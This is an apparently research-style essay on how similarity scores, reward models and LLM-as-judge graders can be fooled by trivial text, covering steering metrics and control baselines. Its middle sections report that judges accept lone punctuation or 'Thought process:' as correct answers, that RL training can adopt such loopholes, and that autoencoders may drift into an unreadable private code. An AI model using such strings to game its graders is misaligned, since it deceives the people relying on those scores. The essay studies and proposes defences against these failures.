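Yüksel, who finished 11th out of more than 2,000, found a similar string with a simple greedy search. The program went through ten token positions twice, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position and keeping the one with the highest average score against a pool of instructions. T5's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the search scored roughly 640,000 strings. The result, "Text this PieceICWLISHTION aslucrarea", ends in the same Romanian word as the winning string and scored higher on average than any natural instruction.

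Yüksel suggests combining the cosine with a classifier that detects valid English. The classifier would filter out the nonsense strings but not "Make this text better", which is valid English and scores well for much the same reason as the nonsense does.

### Every possible one-word answer

Trivial text doesn't always get the highest score. A reward model is a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers so that it can rate a new answer with a single number. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" They tried every token in each model's vocabulary as the answer, about 256,000 for the models based on Gemma and 128,000 for those based on Llama 3. These tokens include punctuation, whitespace and fragments of code,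 so a trivial answer could have scored highest.

In the two models discussed in most detail, the highest-rated words were sensible. The top ratings went to words like "love", "felicity" and "wonder" in a model with 2 billion parameters, and to "freedom" in one with 3 billion. The lowest ratings went mostly to slurs and words for violence in the smaller model, and mostly to code fragments, including long runs of asterisks and # signs, in the larger one.

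The reward models overvalued frequent tokens. But when Christian and colleagues instead ranked answers by their probability under fine-tuned language models, words like "The" and "A" ranked too high. The top answers to the same question can therefore be trivial tokens or meaningful ones, depending on what the researcher measures in the model.

This is a useful counterexample because a reward model usually computes its rating by projecting its last hidden state on a learned direction, much as a researcher projects a state on a bread vector. The difference probably comes from how people obtain the direction. Training on human choices penalises a direction that rates bad answers highly. The usual recipe for a bread vector compares bread only with 99 other words, so it does not penalise a direction that gives full stops a high score.

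A search over single tokens leaves out the case that mattered on Kaggle, where competitors added meaningless text to a reasonable answer.

### A full stop as the answer to a maths problem

Developers also use language models as judges, often giving the judge a question, a reference answer and another model's response, and asking whether the response is correct. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) discovered a problem with this method when a training run collapsed. The model in training had stopped solving problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

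They then tested ten such responses, including a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. These are the percentages that five judges accepted on a set of questions from many subjects:

| Response | Qwen2.5-72B | LLaMA3-70B | GPT-4o | o1 | Claude 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A full stop | 49.7 | 70.9 | 1.9 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| A colon | 49.2 | 77.2 | 4.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| "Thought process:" | 67.0 | 73.0 | 28.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |

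Zhao and colleagues describe the weakness as systemic, but its severity varies by model and question set. On these questions, o1 and Claude 4 accepted few of the trivial responses. On another set, o1 accepted "Thought process:" 10.8% of the time, and GPT-4o accepted punctuation up to 35% of the time on its worst benchmark.

The researchers then trained judges on more bad answers. They took 20,000 solutions written by GPT-4o-mini, kept only the first sentence of each, labelled these as incorrect and added them to 160,000 existing examples. A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on this data accepted none of the ten responses on the multi-subject questions, although it still accepted a lone colon as correct 2.9% of the time on a set of general reasoning questions. It also still agreed closely with human graders. None of the added examples was a lone punctuation mark, so the judge had learned more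 than a list of forbidden strings.

Other remedies worked less well. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a good deal, but asking the judge to reason step by step or taking a majority vote didn't reliably help.

### Which trick does training find?

A judge may accept a full stop without any model ever learning to write one. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found*, studied this with GRPO, a training method that samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They predicted the first trick a model would adopt from its exposure:

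exposure = (how often the model writes it) × (how often the judge accepts it)

Lyu and colleagues tested 14 families of tricks, such as a lone "{" or "Thought process:". Before training, only 19 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 174,760 responses belonged to any of these families, and the model adopted none of the tricks on its own within 300 training steps. The researchers therefore added the tricks to its fine-tuning data, with each family making up between 0.3% and 4% of the examples.

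With this help, the model adopted a trick in 12 of 21 runs on hard questions and in none of 12 runs on easy ones. Most honest answers to a hard question fail, so an accepted trick stands out from its group. In all 12 runs where the model adopted a trick, the first one it adopted had the highest exposure, but it had the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

In four further runs with only two tricks each, the trick that won first was the one the judge accepted less often (61% against 90%, or 69% against 86%). The model wrote it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the other trick, which more than offset the lower acceptance rate. But in three of these runs, the other trick had taken over by step 300. Which trick wins first seems to depend on how often the model writes each one, and the judge's acceptance rates matter more once that trick has become common.

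A judge's ordinary accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the model could exploit it. The model exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard questions. That judge was fine-tuned from one with 93.3% accuracy, which the model exploited in only one run. A newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted essentially one of the 14 strings.

### What carries over from scored text

The T5 encoder, the reward models and the judges all score text, not the internals of the model that wrote it. So we can't conclude from their failures that the model's hidden state at a full stop has a high cosine similarity with the concept vector for bread.

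As with these judges, a cosine score can work well on ordinary text and still rate trivial text highly, so testing it on ordinary text isn't enough. How often the model produces the exploit should matter here too, which makes punctuation more worrying. A model rarely answers a maths problem with "{", but it writes full stops all the time, and some of its sampled answers will have more of them than others. If full stops raise the average cosine to bread, training could favour the choppier answers from the first step. A few extra full stops could also raise the cosine slightly, whereas these judges output only a yes or a no.

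### Text that has to rebuild a hidden state

Natural language autoencoders come closer to the internals. The Gemma 3 27B replication of the copying task used one to turn hidden states into written descriptions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, build them from two copies of a language model. The verbaliser receives a hidden state h and writes a description. The reconstructor sees only the description and produces a vector ĥ, which should be as close to h as possible. The verbaliser's basic reward is

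r = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale the hidden state h to length 1. If ĥ, the vector produced from the verbaliser's text, also has length 1, the squared error equals 2 − 2 cos(h, ĥ), so the verbaliser's reward rises exactly when the cosine does. Training therefore teaches the verbaliser to write text that produces a vector similar to h.

To track progress, they use the fraction of variance explained:

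FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared error when always guessing the mean state)

Fraction of variance explained (FVE) gives no credit for matching the direction that the states share. If the states have unit length and their mean has length 0.8, guessing the mean every time gives an average cosine of 0.8 but an FVE of zero. An FVE of 0.7 would then correspond to a cosine of about 0.95. The finished autoencoders reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8.

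The reward doesn't require descriptions to be readable or true. Because the two models learn together, if the verbaliser wrote "qx" for states about bread, the reconstructor could learn to map "qx" to those states, and the reward would be high. Something like this happened in early experiments, where some runs degenerated into garbled text while the FVE rose. This is the clearest case of optimisation for similarity to a hidden state producing meaningless text, although the target was the state itself, not a concept.

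Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevented a private code from developing by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5 and by penalising the verbaliser for moving too far from its starting behaviour. They still think enough optimisation would probably produce one.

To look for such a code, they changed the wording of finished descriptions and measured how well the reconstructor performed on them. Paraphrasing, reordering the points and translating into French reduced the FVE only slightly, and the drop didn't grow during training. If the code depended on exact wording, the FVE should have fallen further. Rewriting the descriptions for coherence or summarising them reduced it more, but both also remove information.

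They also tested whether editing a description could change the original model's output. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it would normally end with "rabbit". They edited a description of its internal state to mention a mouse instead, rebuilt the state from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's real state. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

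The descriptions nevertheless contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. Claims about the text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and a claim that recurred at several neighbouring tokens was more likely to be true. Removing true claims hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the writing got steadily worse.

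### Good reconstruction from false descriptions

An independent test, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), started one autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B from deliberately false descriptions and another from ordinary ones. The first reached an FVE of 0.68 and the second 0.70. A Claude model judged 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims to be accurate. The second autoencoder's accuracy fell from 21% before reinforcement learning to 7.6% by the end.

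Those rates come from a small model and a small set of training texts. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 did much better: 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of its claims about details were true. But its FVE was lower, at 0.61, so higher similarity doesn't go with truer descriptions across models either.

Part of the explanation may be that the descriptions usually quote the current token correctly, even when the rest is invented. An autoencoder trained to describe only the current token and what should follow it reached an FVE of 0.67. Most of the similarity that the reward measures may therefore come from identifying where in the text the state was recorded, rather than from anything a reader would call the model's thoughts.

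The researchers also tested constant filler by adding the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every starting description. Reinforcement learning removed it within 100 steps. The descriptions were limited to 150 tokens, and a sentence that is the same for every state can't help the reconstructor tell states apart.

Constant filler did well on Kaggle because all the true instructions had similar vectors, and matching what they shared raised the score. With an autoencoder, the reconstructor can learn the shared part, so including it in the description doesn't improve the score. A cosine to a fixed bread vector is more like the Kaggle score, but worse in one respect: the target never changes, so a string that scores high once can be reused for every prompt.

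### The missing experiment

No published work seems to show a model or an optimiser using punctuation or filler to raise the cosine between the model's own state and a concept.

An easy version of this test would be to place each of the 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary after the same prompt, record the hidden state at that token and rank the tokens by their cosine with a bread vector. If "loaf" and "flour" came first, the vector would have passed a test that the T5 score failed. If full stops and newlines came first, the researcher would then repeat the ranking with vectors for justice and jackets. If the same tokens topped all three lists, that would suggest the three vectors share a direction.

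Yüksel's greedy search could then extend the test to longer strings, scoring each string by the average cosine over its tokens. It could also start from a normal sentence about buses and only insert tokens, which would show whether commas and full stops raise the bread score more per inserted token than anything else does.

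## Cosine scores in evaluations of steering and of learned features

When a researcher steers a model by adding the bread vector to a hidden state, the addition directly raises that state's cosine with bread, with no need to search for a string that raises it. The cosine of a steered state therefore can't show whether steering worked, and researchers need other measures of success. Some of those measures can also be gamed, in several cases with punctuation.

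### A score that rises by construction

A state of length 100 at right angles to the bread vector has a cosine of zero with it. Adding 50 units of the bread vector gives the state a length of √(100² + 50²), or about 112, and a cosine of 50/112 = 0.45. The model hasn't yet computed anything from the new state, so the state's score is 0.45 whether the model goes on to write about bread, buses or nothing but newlines.

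Scoring with a second bread vector made from different texts doesn't solve this. If the two vectors have a cosine of 0.8 and the original state is at right angles to both, the score only falls from 0.45 to 0.8 × 0.45 = 0.36.

Reading the score at a later layer helps only partly. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) shows that the added vector persists to the unembedding, because layers only add to the running total. Suppose the rest of the state has grown to length 200 by the later layer. The original 50 units then give a cosine of 0.24 even if no layer has responded to them, so the measured score should be compared with 0.24 rather than zero. A score of 0.35 would mean that later layers added more of the bread direction or that the rest of the state is shorter than assumed.

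A score at an unsteered token is better evidence. If a researcher steers only the prompt and reads the states at the model's reply, the added vector can reach those states only through attention. But attention might copy the vector indiscriminately, as Lindsey suspects it does with the word in the copying task, so even this score doesn't show that the model uses what it copied.

The researcher could also give the finished text to an unsteered copy of the model and score that copy's states. Any rise in the score must then come from the words, which removes the circularity. But this method still has all the problems of scoring free text. For example, if full stops score high against every concept, steering will appear to have worked even when the steered model writes only full stops.

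### Setting the cosine in advance

Some steering methods choose the final cosine first and work out how much of the vector to add. For a state of length r whose cosine with the concept is c, reaching a target cosine γ requires adding

α = r × ( γ √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c )

units. For the state in the example, a target of 0.45 requires about 50 units, 0.7 requires 98 and 0.9 requires 206.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) compares six steering methods on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers steered at every token, three quarters of the way through the network, towards truthfulness, positive sentiment or non-toxic language. The methods that solve for the target cosine at each token reached it almost exactly. Methods that apply one fixed strength to all tokens produced widely varying cosines,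 even after the researchers had tuned the strength so that the average cosine matched the target.

Hitting the target said little about the outcome. These are the results for spherical steering, which turns each state to the target cosine and keeps its length unchanged:

| Target cosine | Change in task score (percentage points) | Perplexity relative to the unsteered model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +1.59 | 1.10 |
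| 0.3 | +6.03 | 1.71 |
| 0.5 | +6.72 | 7.98 |
| 0.7 | +3.45 | 151.8 |

The task score is, for example, the share of continuations with positive sentiment. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text, here Wikipedia passages. The last row has the best cosine score, but it achieves about half the behavioural gain of the row above and does far more damage to the model.

The cosine doesn't determine the outcome of steering, even at a single target value. When Aparin and Gaintseva made the steered states 20% longer at a target cosine of 0.7, perplexity fell from 151.8 times its unsteered level to 83.5 times, although every cosine stayed the same. In another test, they kept the cosine and the length fixed and rotated the rest of the state by 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), which raised perplexity by a little over 20%.

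They suggest that a longer state has room for both the concept and the other information the model needs. That can't be the whole explanation in models that normalise each layer's input, because the next layer then receives only the state's direction, which is the same at either length. Length does affect how far later layers can turn the state, because an update of a given size turns a longer state less.

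The same study also has a result in favour of cosine. Linear classifiers detected concepts almost as well from states rescaled to length 1 as from the original states, while classifiers given only the length were close to chance. For film-review sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 92.4% with rescaled states, 92.5% with the original states and 53.4% with length alone. So ignoring length seems to lose little when detecting these concepts in unsteered states, but this doesn't show that cosine measures success when steering sets the cosine directly.

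### Where very strong steering leads

If an activation of length 100 is orthogonal to the steering vector, adding 200 units of the vector raises the cosine between them from 0 to 0.89, and adding 1,000 units raises it to 0.995. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the steering strength grows without limit, the logits approach those the unembedding would give for the normalised steering vector alone. The output therefore stops depending on the prompt as the cosine approaches 1.

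They also explain why the text becomes repetitive. In a simplified model, they show that steering at strength α multiplies the probability of each token k by exp(α M_k), after which all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. M_k measures how much likelier the token is after contexts about the concept than after other contexts. It follows that

d(log p_k)/dα = M_k − Σ_j p_j M_j

A token gains probability only while its M is above the current average. For example, suppose "bread" has an M of 3, "oven" has 2 and all other tokens have 0. At first the average is near zero, so both words become likelier. As their probabilities grow, the average rises past 2, and "oven" starts to lose probability to "bread" until only "bread" is left.

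Steering a real model too strongly can also make it repeat a single word. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, amplified a feature for hair in Gemma 2. The model wrote a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair when the strength was well chosen, but wrote "hair" over and over when the strength was high.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that, for some layers and concepts, the most likely next token over a range of steering strengths could be a punctuation mark such as "-" or "." rather than a word related to the concept. The raised cosine and the punctuation occur together here, but the researchers raised the cosine first and the punctuation followed. In the exploit, the punctuation would have to come first and raise the cosine.

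How the vectors were built may be part of the reason. The concept texts were a definition followed by simple first-person sentences, while the comparison texts in the main experiments were whatever the model wrote from an empty prompt. The two sets differ in format as well as subject, so the vectors may contain some tendency to end sentences. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check by giving both sets the same format.

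### Why one low part sinks a composite score

To catch texts like "hair hair hair", researchers combine several ratings, usually for how well the text expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads as fluent language. The type of average matters. For three ratings a, b and c, the common choices are:

geometric mean = (a × b × c)^(1/3)

harmonic mean = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

Both count as zero if any rating is zero. The ratings in this invented example run from 0 to 2:

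| Text | Concept | Instruction | Fluency | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good answer with bread in it, slightly clumsy | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.50 |
| A good answer without bread | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 | 0 |
| A mediocre answer that touches on bread | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| "Bread bread bread" | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary mean ranks an answer that ignores the concept above one that partly succeeds, so it rewards not steering at all. The geometric and harmonic means avoid this problem. The harmonic mean is the stricter of the two because it can never exceed three times the lowest rating. With ratings of 2, 2 and 0.1, the ordinary mean is 1.37, the geometric mean is 0.74 and the harmonic mean is 0.27.

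The score also depends on whether the researcher combines the ratings for each text or first averages each rating across texts. If half the texts are "bread bread bread" and half are good answers without bread, each of the three ratings averages 1, and the harmonic mean of those averages is 1, even though every text has a harmonic mean of zero. Combining the ratings for each text before averaging avoids this.

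Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, combine concept, fluency and instruction ratings into one text rating by taking their geometric mean. They then combine the text rating with the share of prompts that steering doesn't push the wrong way and the average shift in logits towards the intended answer. This second step also uses a weighted geometric mean, but it adds a small constant to each part so that a zero in one part doesn't make the total zero. With equal weights, a constant of 0.01, a share of 0.9 and an average shift of 2, a text rating of zero gives a total of 0.26, and a text rating of 1 gives 1.23.

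A composite score can reflect a failure only if one of its components measures it. If a researcher uses the cosine as the concept rating, weak steering that changes nothing in the text might get a cosine of 0.2 alongside perfect ratings for instruction and fluency. The harmonic mean is then 0.5, but it would be zero if a reader had found no bread in the text and rated the concept zero. Judge models can fail too, since some mark a lone full stop as a correct answer.

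### AxBench and the choice of strength

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues published in 2025, rates only the finished text. Its three ratings are for concept, fluency and instruction-following, and the total is their harmonic mean. Adding a vector to the model's states therefore earns nothing unless the text changes. These are some scores for Gemma-2-9B with steering at two different layers, as Arad and colleagues report them:

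| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1, a trained steering method | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference of average states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| Features of a sparse autoencoder | 0.191 | 0.140 |

The difference of averages is the method most similar to the bread vector, and it scores less than a third as high as prompting the model. So a vector that lets a researcher raise the cosine as far as they like may be a poor way to change what the model writes.

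Since results depend heavily on steering strength, researchers usually try several strengths and keep the best. They should choose the strength on one set of prompts and report its score on another. Suppose ten strengths work equally well, a researcher scores each on ten texts, and the scores of single texts have a standard deviation of 0.6. If the scores are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the ten mean scores will be too high by about 0.29 on average. That is nearly as large as the score for the difference of averages at layer 20.

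Becker and colleagues compute steering vectors on 80% of their prompts and evaluate them on the remaining 20%. To choose a steering strength, they draw several candidates from a normal distribution and compare how far each shifts the logits. If they compared the candidates on the same prompts they used for scoring, the results would have this upward bias.

Their method also uses the cosine between the steering vector and a concept vector for the prompt to decide where to look for a steering strength. This cosine sets the centre and width of the search distribution, with a different rule for cosines above 0.2. If a shared direction gave unrelated vectors a cosine of 0.6, every prompt would count as a close match.

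### The probability of the concept in the output

An alternative to the cosine is the probability that the model's output expresses the concept. Taimeskhanov and colleagues predict that this probability follows an S-curve as steering strength increases. An invented example shows how the probability differs from a cosine. Each unit of the bread vector adds 0.1 to the log-odds that the next word is about bread. Before steering, the log-odds are −5 in a recipe and −10 in a bus timetable.

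| Units added to a state of length 100 | Cosine with bread | Probability of a bread word in the recipe | Probability of a bread word in the timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | 0.005% |
| 25 | 0.24 | 7.6% | 0.06% |
| 50 | 0.45 | 50% | 0.7% |
| 100 | 0.71 | 99.3% | 50% |

At a cosine of 0.45, the model is about 75 times as likely to produce a bread word in the recipe as in the timetable. The cosine doesn't reflect this difference because it contains no information about which words the model was already likely to produce.

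Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain such differences. For a small push v, they show that the change in the probability of the concept's words is approximately the product of three factors:

- capacity, or how much the push changes the logits at all
- responsiveness, which is √(P(1 − P)) if P is the current probability of the concept's words
- alignment, the correlation between the logit changes and membership of the list of concept words

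Across four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84%, and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. With low alignment, steering along a concept's direction could make the concept's words less likely. The cosine-to-concept score would have risen in all three cases.

Their word lists include a token for a concept only if the token appears in texts about that concept and never in neutral texts. Full stops appear in both, so a model can't raise the measure by writing them.

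Measuring the concept in sampled text is less strict. Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested 11 models on 12 concepts, with 32 completions for each of 12 prompts at every steering strength. A judge model classified each completion as expressing the concept or not. Its instructions allowed any related word to count, even in nonsensical text, so "bread bread bread" would pass. The curves mostly had the predicted shape, but some rose, dipped and rose again.

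They examined one of these dips, which occurred when they steered Gemma 3 1B towards evil. At moderate strengths, the model wrote words such as "cold" and "sad", and the judge wrongly counted them as evil. Giving the judge stricter instructions, with examples of gloomy but harmless text, largely removed the early rise. The measured concept probability can therefore mislead researchers too, but it should fall when the output turns into punctuation, while the cosine keeps rising with steering strength.

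### Features that detect and features that produce

A direction that reacts to a concept in the input may do little to produce it in the output. Arad and colleagues studied this in sparse autoencoders, the networks that break a hidden state into many features. They first apply the unembedding to a feature's direction, which gives a list of the 20 tokens the feature seems to promote. Two scores then use that list:

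- The input score is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also on the list.
- The output score comes from amplifying the feature while the model reads "In my experience,". It is roughly the probability that the model then gives to the best-placed token on the list.

A feature in layer 8 that responded to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of only 0.000005. Steering strongly with it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The hair feature, in layer 22, had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Few features scored high on both. Features that detect a concept in the input were common in the first half of the network, and features that produce a concept in the output were common in the last third.

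The distinction between detecting a concept in the input and producing it in the output weakens the link between steering with a concept vector and scoring with it. A vector from early layers might detect bread well but steer badly. In later layers, a high score may mean that the model is about to say "bread", not that it has been reading about it.

Shafran and Geva's results suggest that one direction can both steer a model and detect a concept fairly well. They restricted classifiers to directions that the rest of the network is sensitive to. This improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and reduced concept detection accuracy by only 3%.

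Arad and colleagues also used the output score to select features for AxBench. Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 gave results of 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31, which they describe as a nearly threefold improvement over Wu and colleagues' results. But their run without selection scored 0.293 and 0.387, so selection raised the scores by 86% and 21%. Selection also dropped the concepts whose features were hard to steer with, while the scores for other methods still include their difficult concepts.

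### A punctuation feature takes the tests

Imagine a feature that fires only on full stops and makes the model write them. Its token list contains "." and variants such as "..." and ".)". Every token that activates it is on the list, so its input score is 1. Amplifying it makes a full stop very likely, so its output score is also close to 1.

The punctuation feature would also do well on generation success, the measure Arad and colleagues use for steering outside AxBench, which counts how many tokens from the feature's list appear in a text of up to 20 tokens. The best features in their experiment averaged between 1.1 and 1.4. Two short sentences contain two full stops, so the punctuation feature could score 2 without changing the text. Arad and colleagues compare their selection with random sets of features, but their main text has no test on punctuation. Subtracting the count from unsteered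 text would remove this advantage.

### Scores from similar sentences

ConceptSim uses the sentences that activate a feature instead of a token list. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* to judge features without human raters. A separate encoder, Sentence-BERT, turns each sentence that activates the feature into a vector e(s), and the score is the average cosine over all pairs:

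ConceptSim = average of cos(e(s), e(s′)) over pairs of activating sentences

Sentences about cybersecurity should resemble each other more than random news items do, so Le Bail and colleagues compare datasets by subtracting the average similarity between sentences in each dataset and dividing by the standard deviation.

The full-stop feature fails this test, as it should. If nearly every sentence ends in a full stop, the activating sentences are almost the whole dataset, so their average similarity is close to the dataset's average and the standardised score is about zero. One of Le Bail and colleagues' baselines comes close to testing this, though that wasn't its purpose. Independent component analysis gave features that were active on 100% of sentences, with standardised scores between 0.007 and 0.056. Features from Le Bail and colleagues' own method were active on about 10% of sentences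 and scored between 0.35 and 0.47.

A boilerplate feature would be harder to catch. Suppose it fires on news items that end with the same subscription notice, and the notice accounts for 40% of the squared length of each sentence vector. If the remaining parts are as similar as random sentences, with an average cosine of 0.1, the activating sentences have an average cosine of

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46

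With a standard deviation of 0.12 across the dataset, the standardised score is 3, several times higher than any of the reported averages. The score correctly indicates that the activating sentences are coherent, but not whether they share a subject or only a boilerplate notice. Le Bail and colleagues report no test on boilerplate in their main text.

Sentence length might also inflate the score. If the encoder averages token vectors that share a direction, longer texts have more similar embeddings, as Mitra and Kumar found for language models. A feature that fires on long sentences would then score higher whatever the sentences are about.

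### Scores from similar tokens

A researcher can apply the same idea to a feature's token list by averaging the cosines between the embeddings of all pairs of tokens. The full-stop feature could score very well on this measure. Suppose 15 of its 20 tokens are variants of the full stop with a cosine of 0.7 to each other, and all other pairs have a cosine of 0.1. The average over the 190 pairs is 0.43, which is higher than the score of a list of 20 different baking words with a cosine of 0.4 for each pair. Spelling variants raise the average in the same way. The top five tokens for the "primary" feature were all versions of that word with different capitals or spacing.

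A boilerplate feature's score depends on the embeddings. "Rights" and "reserved" have little meaning in common, so they would score high only if the embeddings place frequently co-occurring words close together.

The method that produces the list can also favour certain tokens. One such method is the logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to states from earlier layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave some tokens systematically more probability than the model's final layer did. The gap was about 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model. Their alternative, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer and greatly reduces this bias.

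The bias was measured on hidden states, but a list of tokens made from a feature's direction could inherit it. If the favoured tokens resemble one another, even unrelated features will get lists that look coherent. Centring the embeddings would remove the similarity that all tokens share, but variants of the full stop would probably still resemble each other. A researcher who ranks thousands of features by this score could therefore find punctuation near the top.

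## Control baselines that would rule the exploits out

A control for a similarity score is a case where the concept is absent but everything else is kept as similar as possible. If the score is just as high in the control, it isn't evidence of the concept. Researchers have applied controls like this to other measures of neural network internals, and some popular measures failed.

### Interpretable features in a random network

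In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on random versions of language models. They compared trained Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, to three random versions of each. The first had the weights from before training, the second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, and the third matched the second but kept the trained token embeddings.

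They then measured how interpretable the features were. For each of 100 features per autoencoder, a language model wrote a description of what activates the feature. A language model then used only that description to judge whether the marked tokens in a text activate the feature. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

In Pythia-6.9B, the results for the trained and random models overlapped. The gap was larger in the smallest models, so the title slightly overstates the results. In another control, Heap and colleagues kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token occurred. Scores fell to near chance. The features of a random network therefore seem to be interpretable because each token has a consistent embedding, which the network passes on. One such feature fired on the word "trainers" and another on "papers".

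Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, the entropy of each feature's activation across tokens, which is low if the feature fires on a single token. This entropy rose with depth in trained models but tended to stay lower in random ones. They claim that a high interpretability score doesn't show that an autoencoder learned something from a trained model, though they don't rule out that it did.

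*SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B with more measures and found that whether a random model looks as good as a trained one depends on the measure. The trained model did much better at classifying texts from a few features, only slightly better on interpretability, and worse on a test that edits features to disrupt one classifier at a time.

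Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model trained and restricted the autoencoder instead. In one baseline, each feature's direction starts at random and must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction. Restricted and normal autoencoders scored similarly on interpretability (0.87 and 0.90), classification from a single feature (0.69 and 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 and 0.72). Causal editing tests whether changing features changes one fact in the output without changing others.

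This baseline is less random than it sounds. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 with some useful direction, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, causal editing scored 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.74 for normal training. But classification from a single feature reached 0.70 at one setting, the same as with normal training. They explain that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance. Picking the best of many layers creates the same problem on a smaller scale.

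### Control tasks and sanity checks

These studies had two well-known forerunners. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read a property such as a word's part of speech from a model's states. To find out how much a probe could learn by itself, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. They define selectivity as

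selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe on the first layer of ELMo | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real task, but the one with a hidden layer can memorise nearly any tags, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the states. The control also changed a comparison between layers. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was lower on the first (26.0 against 31.4).

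*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, still presents control tasks, in which a probe predicts a random tag assigned to each word, as a baseline for probes. However, high accuracy on a control task doesn't prove that the probe itself learned much. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a new kind of probe that predicted random tags with 74.48% accuracy, although the study's other evidence suggested that this probe learned little by itself. The paper argues that a model's states can contain the information needed to predict the tags even when the tags are random. For example, a state usually identifies its word, which determines the tag.

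Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter for a classifier's decision. They replaced the classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and separately trained a classifier on shuffled labels. Guided backpropagation gave nearly the same map even when all the weights were random. Its maps also resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the classifier at all. Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests.

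Guided backpropagation passed later, when *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object. In an image with a single object, a method that highlights the object looks right whatever the classifier has learned. With two objects, researchers can check whether the map highlights the one that determines the label. A good method can therefore fail a control if the test material contains only one thing to find. Researchers should likewise test a score for bread on texts in which several concepts could score high.

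### Twelve controls for a concept score

The last column of the table shows whether each control is established practice, has been used in only a few studies of this kind, or is a proposal that follows from the evidence so far.

| Control and how to compute it | Rules out | Passes if | Leaves open | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial strings: put a full stop, a newline, "the" and other filler at the same position, and take the highest score | Scores that filler can reach | The real text scores higher | Strings not on the list | Proposal |
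| Unrelated concepts: score the same states against about 100 other vectors made the same way | A direction that all states share | The concept beats nearly all the others | Related concepts, such as food in general | Established |
| Other prompts: leave the concept out, or mention it without an instruction | The presence of the word | The instruction adds to both scores | Whether anything uses the change | A few studies |
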